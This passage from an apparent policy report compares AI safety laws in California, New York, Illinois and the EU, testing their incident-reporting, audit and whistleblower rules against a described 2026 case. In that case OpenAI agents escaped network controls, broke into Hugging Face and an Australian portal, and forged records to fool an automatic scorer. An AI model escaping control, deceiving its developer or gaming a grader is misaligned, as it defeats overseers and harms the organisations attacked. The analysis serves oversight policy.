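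Since 2016 the US Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This is a sensible model, because the secret reaches someone who can act on it without reaching a competitor. Its weakness is that it requires a suspected violation. Extending it to serious but lawful dangers, as the federal bill's approach suggests, would add very little risk to trade secrets, provided that officials keep them confidential.

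When employees report a danger confidentially, the public may never learn of the warning or of what officials did with it. This is the best reason for allowing public disclosure as a last resort. The Medicare case shows that officials can be slow even to notice a warning, and an employee should not have to wait indefinitely. But nobody can undo publication. A fair rule would probably let employees disclose fairly early that a danger exists, but require a much more urgent case before they publish technical details that would help someone exploit it.

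Conversations with invited evaluators should be easier to arrange than any of this. OpenAI kept the right to cut non-public information from METR's report, so it could let staff speak fairly freely without a careless remark automatically reaching the public. The protection is imperfect, because evaluators may also work with rival developers and hackers may break into their computers. Balesni's discussions with other companies were riskier, since a slip could give a secret directly to a competitor. OpenAI would have good reason to set stricter rules for those discussions and to ask for a second person's approval before anyone sent a document.

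Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could write these rules before the next investigation, list the information that staff must never share, name someone who can answer questions about unclear cases the same day, and give the evaluators a copy. Employees who followed the rules could then cite them in court, while those who broke them would have little reason to complain about dismissal.

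## California's SB 53 and the incident it did not cover

OpenAI writes its own rules about what staff may tell outsiders, but since 1 January 2026 California has restricted what those rules can forbid. The restrictions are part of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which state senator Scott Wiener wrote and Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It was the first US state law to combine disclosure duties for frontier developers with protection for their employees. Its first serious test was the attack on Hugging Face, which the state decided OpenAI did not have to report.

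### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, linked the new version of SB 53 to that phrase.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for better evidence. Developers also have much of the expertise. The state therefore lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives public bodies the job of checking. What the state learns should help it write better rules later.

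In practice, SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

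An early example of this informal checking came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company rated a "high" cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied breaking the law. The group could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law only because the company had published its commitments and SB 53 had made them binding.

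### What developers must do

Most of the law depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk". According to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
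- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Companies whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year are classed as "large" developers and have the most duties.

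| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a report on each new model | All covered developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the time of release | The public |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), in confidence |
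| Report a critical safety incident | All covered developers | 15 days after discovery | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All covered developers | 24 hours after discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police |

The safety framework must address ten subjects, including how the developer secures its models against theft and how it handles models that get around oversight during internal deployment. It must also describe the developer's approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require hiring any. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, according to an analysis that month by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not include this requirement.

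A developer must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so that model needed no public report. The law addresses internal deployment mainly through the confidential summaries. These cover "any assessment" the developer has made, so their value depends on how thorough those assessments are.

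Developers may cut trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the cuts and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

Only the attorney general can sue over these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Smaller developers also have to report incidents, but this penalty does not apply to them.

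It is unclear which companies have to comply with SB 53. At an Assembly hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was still unclear whether anyone was complying. Anthropic's witness said that one of the models in the company's recent incidents was not a frontier model, and questioned whether the computing threshold was right (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). A developer knows how much computing power it has used, but outsiders usually have to estimate it.

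### What employees may report

SB 53 gives its special protection to a "covered employee", meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Covered employees can make a report if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Cal OES is not on this list, although it receives the developers' incident reports.

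Large developers also have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Whoever uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and senior officers see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except reports that accuse them personally. This could help with one problem at OpenAI, where the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board in early July. But a quarterly briefing would have been too slow, since the attack began two weeks after the responders learned of the board.

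The protection against retaliation is strong for people who qualify. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the employer has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the employer's conduct would frighten other staff into silence. If one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had made a protected report, the company would have needed much more than a general accusation of misconduct to win in court. Talking to METR would not count as a protected report, because a private evaluator is not on the list of recipients.

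*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' complaints that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. One change removed contractors from coverage. "Illusion" is a little strong, because safety staff do gain some protection and California's general whistleblower law still lets any employee report a violation of SB 53. But the critics are right about people outside the safety teams who see a danger that breaks no law. The engineer who maintained the server that OpenAI's agents took over, for example, probably would not be a covered employee.

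### Applying the definition to Hugging Face

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The table applies each of them to the attack.

| Kind of incident | What happened | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | Agents took credentials and code; nobody was hurt | No |
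| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An unsupervised cyberattack by agents that had evaded control, but with no deaths and no sign of damage near $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no injury | No |
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Some deception, with an arguable connection to the rest | Probably not, but open to dispute |

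The attack matches two of the law's descriptions of catastrophic conduct, an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control, but the law does not cover it because it did too little damage. At the August hearing, OpenAI's witness declined to classify the attack in legal terms because words like "loss of control" have both technical and legal meanings. The classification makes no difference under SB 53, which counts loss of control only if someone dies or is injured.

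The provision on deception is the only one that does not require any harm, and each part of it needs checking:

- **Deception of the developer.** Agents forged some of their own records to fool OpenAI's automatic scorer, so this part is probably met.
- **Subverting controls or monitoring.** Agents escaped OpenAI's network controls, but they did it by exploiting software weaknesses, which is not obviously deception. Their forgeries were aimed at a scorer, and it is debatable whether a program that grades answers counts as monitoring.
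- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.** ExploitGym was an evaluation designed to elicit hacking. Nobody designed it to make agents deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion probably does not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes this kind of test, but the wording of the statute is narrower.
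- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** OpenAI could point out that it has shut down the research model. A regulator could reply that agents able to break into one company unasked might do the same to a hospital or a power grid. The law does not define a material increase, and the developer makes the first judgement because it decides whether to file a report.

The attack is more likely to fail this last requirement than any other, but whether it does is a closer question than most of the public discussion suggests. The Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes reportable incidents as those causing death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omits the provision on deception.

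Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the hearing that the attack did not meet the threshold. He did not explain how his office had applied each part of the definition. He also spoke too early to know about the forgeries, since METR's researchers did not learn until their third visit, on 15 and 16 August, that agents had succeeded in falsifying records. In September a spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state. That principle is reasonable, but it does not settle whether this incident was reportable.

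A report might not have made much difference. OpenAI identified its models on 20 July, so the deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. The state's form requires little more than the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal deployment. Even if the law had covered near misses, OpenAI's report on its 5 July discovery that agents had seized an internal server would not have been due until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

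A broader definition would have been more useful for incidents that OpenAI did not disclose voluntarily. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so a report would have been due by 27 August. OpenAI did not email the Australian agency until 10 September. Cal OES can pass incident reports to the federal government, which could then have alerted Australia, though this would be an indirect way to warn a victim.

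### One definition, several checks

The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion affects more than incident reports. Developers' safety frameworks and confidential summaries only have to address catastrophic risk, so developers can leave smaller dangers out of both. Employees can report a danger that breaks no law only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The definition of a covered employee also depends on the definition of a critical safety incident.

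A narrow definition can therefore act as a common-cause failure, weakening developer and employee reports at once. Suppose only 20 of every 100 serious episodes are large enough to meet it. Even if every developer complied perfectly and every covered employee were willing to report, the state would learn of at most 20 through these routes. Both kinds of report would miss the other 80, so improving one could not make up for the weakness of the other.

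The part of the law on employees repeats the definitions in a slightly broader form. It covers models below the computing threshold and counts property damage caused by the theft of a model's weights. Neither difference would have made it cover the attack on Hugging Face.

One way around the threshold is to report that a large developer has broken its own safety framework. SB 53 requires these developers to follow their frameworks, so breaking one violates the law even if nobody is hurt, and California's general whistleblower law lets any employee report a violation to a government agency. If OpenAI's framework had promised to monitor research tests as closely as its coding models, an employee could have reported in June that the company was not doing so. Disclosure therefore supports employee reporting, because a published promise makes a breach easier to identify and report. But the risk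 of being reported also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

### Would SB 1047 have done better?

Before SB 53, Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits and the ability to shut a model down. Eight members of Congress from California objected that the dangers were "hypothetical", and Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. KQED quotes his argument that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The same objection applies to SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest models.

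Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is probably right. The bill's final text gave developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted on its own without a user's request, even if nobody was injured. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack had not increased that risk, and it disclosed the attack publicly within 72 hours anyway.

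Audits might have helped more. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let California start work on compulsory audits and further measures to prevent loss of control. Encode has an interest in saying so, since the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists it, under its earlier name, as a co-sponsor. Still, a competent auditor could well have noticed that OpenAI monitored its research tests much less than its coding models. But an annual audit could have missed this, especially if it took place before the research model existed.

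SB 1047's modest shutdown requirement applied only to models that developers themselves controlled, a limit the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed in its analysis of the bill. The requirement might have shortened the five and a half hours that OpenAI took to begin stopping its test on 19 July. But in late June and early July the company could have stopped its tests and chose to continue them, and a better shutdown capability would not have changed that decision.

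### The case for starting small

A bill that becomes law does more than a stronger one that the governor vetoes. Wiener made roughly this argument to KQED in July, when he said he had worked hard to produce a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. He still considered SB 53 strong, though unfinished. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill grew weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. A late amendment, made in September, limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. The privacy committee held a second hearing on the amended bill on 11 September 2025 and allowed two main witnesses on each side to speak for two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). These witnesses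 had eight minutes in total, which was little time to examine a definition on which much of the law depends.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also makes a principled case for a narrow law, praising SB 53 for choosing disclosure over rigid technical requirements or approval before release. Experts still disagree about what counts as dangerous behaviour, so detailed rules could be wrong or soon out of date. The article argues for collecting information first, then regulating risks that have appeared.

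This is a good argument for narrow technical requirements but a weak one for narrow incident reporting. Agents broke into a real company, which is the kind of demonstrated risk that should inform later laws, yet SB 53 did not require anyone to report it to the state. A confidential report burdens a developer far less than a technical mandate does. The best reason for a high threshold is that trivial reports could overwhelm a small office. California could avoid most of them by adding one fairly clear category, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

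### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In a letter to Newsom that August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), it asked the state to accept compliance with other frameworks instead. The final law grants a small part of this request by allowing Cal OES to accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents.

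On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI changed its position and called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, and it wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). One aim was to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

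These proposals are sensible, and compulsory monitoring could have shortened OpenAI's long delays in finding its own incidents. But the results would go to the developer, and the state would learn of them only if the law also required developers to report smaller incidents.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra cost could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. OpenAI itself warned in 2025 that early-stage companies often cannot absorb such costs. The worry is fair in general but matters less here, because SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It would become more serious if California extended the monitoring rule to smaller companies. Kimura also accepts that the protections may be necessary even if they benefit OpenAI.

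The proposal came very late in the legislative year. The governor's deadline for signing bills passed on 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In November, Ziosi and co-authors still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to secure, which suggests that the legislature had not fixed the definition. A separate bill, SB 813, would set up a state commission on AI safety standards. It had passed the Senate 31 to 7 before an Assembly hearing on 1 July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

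### Can the state use what it receives?

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the agency's secure portal, where developers can file their reports and summaries and members of the public can report incidents. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had arrived, Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI had not met the threshold. He did not answer the question, or say whether the office had received any of the quarterly summaries that large developers owe even when no incident has occurred.

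Snow also said that the office was still establishing its standard procedures for responding to extreme AI incidents, seven months after the law took effect. Staff had briefed developers on their reporting duties only after the summer's attacks. The office runs the state's cybersecurity centre, which should help it understand a break-in, but judging whether a model's deception shows an increased risk of catastrophe takes a rather different skill. Michael Chen, a co-author of the Carnegie report, has since joined Cal OES, which is a small but encouraging sign.

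The office must review developers' incident reports and can forward them to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies, but SB 53 does not let it order a developer to pause a test or open its records. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, so the state can act without an incident report if it learns of the incident another way.

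Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that OpenAI's voluntary disclosures would probably be more useful than anything the state received under SB 53. She was very likely right about this incident, because OpenAI's technical report contained far more than the state's form requires. A disclosure law is most needed when a company would prefer to say nothing, and the German wiki and Medicare cases suggest this happens.

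### The first summaries in 2027

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so it may show how many incidents developers reported, and perhaps what kinds, but it will not name the companies. The law does not require the report to cover the confidential summaries on internal deployment.

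The first report could easily list zero incidents for a year in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal. A zero could mean that no incident met the definition, that developers failed to notice one, or that they noticed one and did not report it. Cal OES could make the figure more informative by also stating how many developers had filed their quarterly summaries, which would help answer Bauer-Kahan's question about compliance without revealing secrets.

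The attorney general has to publish similar figures on employees' reports. These figures will include only reports that reached the attorney general's office, so a company could receive dozens of warnings through its anonymous channel without any of them appearing. A low number will also be hard to interpret, because staff may have had little to report or may have been afraid to speak up.

The state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update three of the law's definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These determine whom the law covers. Newsom's spokesperson defended SB 53 to Mission Local as designed to be updated this way as threats evolve. The department can suggest a lower computing threshold, but the law does not require it to reconsider what counts as a critical safety incident.

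## New York, Illinois and the European Union: faster reports, audits and a reporting channel

New York and Illinois built their laws on California's SB 53 and copied its definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. New York shortened the reporting deadline, and Illinois added a compulsory audit. The European Union developed its rules separately. They call for outside evaluation of new models, and the EU has opened its own channel for whistleblowers. Of the three, only the EU would probably have expected OpenAI to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

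### New York: 72 hours and a register

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds as SB 53: 10²⁶ computing operations for a frontier model and $500 million in annual revenue for a large developer. The model must also be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, a condition any popular chatbot should meet.

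The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California allows 15 days. Both states set a 24-hour limit when danger is imminent. The 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. The Act does not specify which applies if the two moments are weeks apart. Illinois also allows 72 hours but uses only the reasonable-belief test, which gives a company less room to finish its investigation before reporting, the reason OpenAI gave for its delay over Medicare.

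New York's reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue.

Large developers must also register, name their main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's running costs. The office will publish a list of those that have filed. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, but the list should show which companies accept that the law applies to them, a question California's legislators were still asking in August.

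The office is very new. In September, less than four months before the law takes effect, Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The fees should help the office grow. It could also draw on the expertise of other government bodies, because the Act lets it share reports with them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sending the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

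The RAISE Act contains nothing on employees, but it leaves rights under other laws intact, and New York's general whistleblower law covers some dangers that involve no violation of law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) is therefore right about the Act but too sweeping about the state when it concludes that New York "lacks whistleblower provisions entirely". An engineer in New York could in some cases be better protected than one in California, where the special protection covers only safety staff and catastrophic risks. Unlike California's law, however, the RAISE Act does not require developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, or to pass those concerns on to directors.

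It doesn't require independent evaluation either. A large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors and, when it releases a model, state how far they were involved, but it can lawfully state that they weren't involved at all.

### Illinois: an audit every year

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires AI developers to have independent third-party audits of their safety practices, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The paper describes the three state laws as apparently coordinated, with California's requiring transparency, New York's adding an oversight office and Illinois's adding the audit.

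The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework also begins in 2028, though this changes little for companies that already have one under SB 53. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports might not appear until well into 2028 or even 2029.

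The auditor does not need a licence, but it must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

The audit covers the section of the Act on safety frameworks, public reports on new models and confidential summaries of the risks of internal deployment. Since developers must follow their own frameworks, the auditor has to check whether they do. Frameworks must deal with internal deployment, so an auditor could ask how a company monitors models it never intends to release, which is where OpenAI's monitoring was weakest in July.

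The audit does not formally cover the sections on reporting incidents and protecting employees. A developer could report an incident late, or punish an employee for giving a warning, and still pass. The framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor checking it might notice such a problem, but the Act does not require the auditor to look for one.

The developer must give auditors everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. It may require them to read material on its premises, and may forbid them to copy it or take notes. These precautions are an understandable way to protect trade secrets, but they could make a long investigation very awkward. METR's researchers, for example, needed an AI model to get through 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI, a task nobody could do from memory.

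The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have the power to do their jobs. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

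The Act entitles even those officials only to a redacted version. The developer must describe and justify its cuts, but an official who doubts the justification has no clear way to check it. METR secured a better arrangement at OpenAI, where its researchers could tell readers whether the company had made important cuts without disclosing them. Illinois could let auditors do the same at almost no cost.

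The rules on independence are also fairly weak. A ban on financial interests clearly stops an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but it is unclear whether it would stop a firm from earning millions as the developer's consultant or accepting free use of its models, as METR did. The report must disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit, but disclosure does not remove them. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between the industry and audit firms, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Illinois requires none of these, although research on factory pollution suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor.

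### Can staff talk to the auditor?

Illinois protects safety staff who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. They can report to a manager, the attorney general, a federal authority or the emergency management agency, and can use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. Both Illinois and California's SB 53 require an anonymous internal channel, though Davis Wright Tremaine treats the Illinois channel as an improvement on California's law. Illinois does add the hotline and the right to report to the agency that receives incident reports, which California left off its list.

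The auditor is not on the list of recipients, so an engineer who tells the auditor that a manager cut a test short gets no explicit protection from the Act. This is an odd omission, because the state requires the company to admit an auditor but leaves staff to judge whether it is safe to be frank. Many would probably decide it is unsafe after the dismissals at OpenAI in October.

Employee reports can partly solve this problem. A company that withholds material the auditor needs is breaking the Act, so a safety employee who knows about it can report it to the attorney general. The audit and the reporting channel complement each other because the audit creates a new kind of wrongdoing for staff to report, and staff know about files that an auditor may never hear of.

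But SB 315 itself does little to enforce this protection. It doesn't list retaliation among the violations that can lead to a fine, and it creates no private right to sue. An employee fired in retaliation would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 leaves in place. California's law is stronger in this respect because it makes the employer prove its case by clear and convincing evidence.

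### The European Union: a binding act and a voluntary code

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold than the American states do. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for staff at AI companies, the Act's safety rules bind any company that has used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a company by granting a waiver. Companies bound by the rules must evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

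The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI sets out in detail how a company can comply. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to prove by other means that it complies. According to the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign may get more requests for information and for access to their models, so that the AI Office can run its own evaluations. None of the three American state laws gives an agency comparable power to test a model itself.

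Signatories must assess and manage four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code treats loss of control as a risk in its own right, whereas SB 53 covers models that evade control only where more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage could result.

For each new model, signatories should bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as running their own tests. The Code sets out what these evaluators need:

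- access to the model, possibly including its internal workings, its chain of thought and a version with most safeguards removed, where security allows;
- documents such as the system prompt, information on training data and earlier test results;
- enough time before release, with at least 20 business days recommended;
- enough computing power, staff and engineering help.

Twenty business days is more than three times as long as METR's researchers spent at OpenAI, but the Code's evaluators test a new model. METR's team was investigating an incident, and a pre-release test would not have revealed what 1,200 agents did in July.

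A company is exempt from hiring outside evaluators for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This avoids much pointless work on minor updates, but the comparison will rest largely on the developer's own tests. If a model behaves well only because it recognises those tests, the developer may conclude that it is similar to the last one and skip the outside evaluation that might have exposed the mistake. The rules would then allow a common-cause failure, in which one error defeats both the internal tests and the outside evaluation.

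Incident deadlines depend on the harm:

| Type of incident | Deadline for reporting to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, whether to people's health or basic rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. Reports must include the chain of events, a root-cause analysis and any corrective measures. The American states require far less. OpenAI excluded from METR's investigation the question of how the agents' behaviour arose in training, but a company reporting under the Code would have to address the cause. The company would still do the analysis itself, so a regulator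 would need some technical skill to challenge it.

Signatories also promise not to retaliate against anyone who learns about serious risks through work for the company and gives the authorities information they have reasonable grounds to believe. The promise is broad because it also covers people who are not employees and dangers that do not break a law. Companies must remind their workers of the policy every year, let staff challenge decisions about risk and keep their risk teams independent.

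The AI Office opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive was due to extend to the AI Act in August 2026, giving enforceable protection to employees whose contracts fall under EU law. Most people who build frontier models work elsewhere. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but SB 53's list of recipients does not include foreign regulators. If OpenAI dismissed that engineer, the main defence would be a promise in a code the company signed voluntarily. The AI Office might take a breach of that promise seriously, but it could hardly reinstate the engineer.

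To judge whether the channel works, outsiders would need to know how many reports it receives, how many come from inside frontier developers and how many lead to an inquiry. The AI Office could publish these figures without identifying anyone.

### The three regimes side by side

| | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure rule** | Public safety frameworks and model reports; confidential summaries on internal deployment; incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same, with incident reports to two bodies; frameworks required from 2028 | Incident reports within 2 to 15 days, followed by updates and a root-cause analysis |
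| **Employee reporting** | Nothing in the RAISE Act; the state's general whistleblower law applies | Ban on retaliation against safety staff; anonymous internal channel; state hotline | Promise not to retaliate; AI Office channel; Whistleblowing Directive for contracts under EU law |
| **Independent evaluation** | Developers describe any use of outside assessors, but need not use them | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluation of new models, unless similarly safe or safer |
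| **Timing** | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Signatories expected to comply since August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 |

Although they sit in the same row of the table, the EU's outside evaluation examines what a model can do and how it behaves, while the Illinois audit checks whether the company did what it had promised. A company could pass the audit by faithfully carrying out poor tests, or do badly in it even though its model was harmless. The two would be more useful together, since auditors could use the evaluators' results to see which promises mattered most. Large companies will soon face both, but no rule requires evaluators in Europe to share their findings with auditors in Illinois.

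### Would they require a report if nobody was hurt?

Suppose that a developer's agents break into another company, copy private files and injure nobody.

| Regime | Must the developer report it? | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Only if the damage exceeds $1 billion, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
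| Illinois | The same | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours |
| European Union | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office | 5 days, or 2 if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |

The states' shorter deadline therefore helps little with most attacks of this kind. If OpenAI had accepted on 20 July that its agents' deception met the definition, its reports to New York and Illinois would have been due on 23 July, two days after its public statement. If it had relied on the narrow reading that California's officials adopted, it would not have had to report to either state.

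The Code would have required a report by about 25 July, counting from the day OpenAI identified its models. It may not have covered the research model behind most of the attacking agents, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. But the other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, so OpenAI could not easily have argued that the whole attack fell outside the rules. The Commission was not due to begin enforcement until August, so in July the EU was still relying on the signatories' good faith.

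The Medicare breach makes the difference clearer. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, so a five-day deadline would have expired by 17 August at the latest. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency 24 days after that. Reporting to an office in Brussels would have been an indirect way to warn the Australian government, and it is uncertain whether the Code covers victims outside the EU. Still, a regulator would have known that an Australian government portal had a security flaw. The 15,000 edits to the German wiki are a harder case even under the EU's rules, because anyone can edit a wiki and the damage may not have been "serious".

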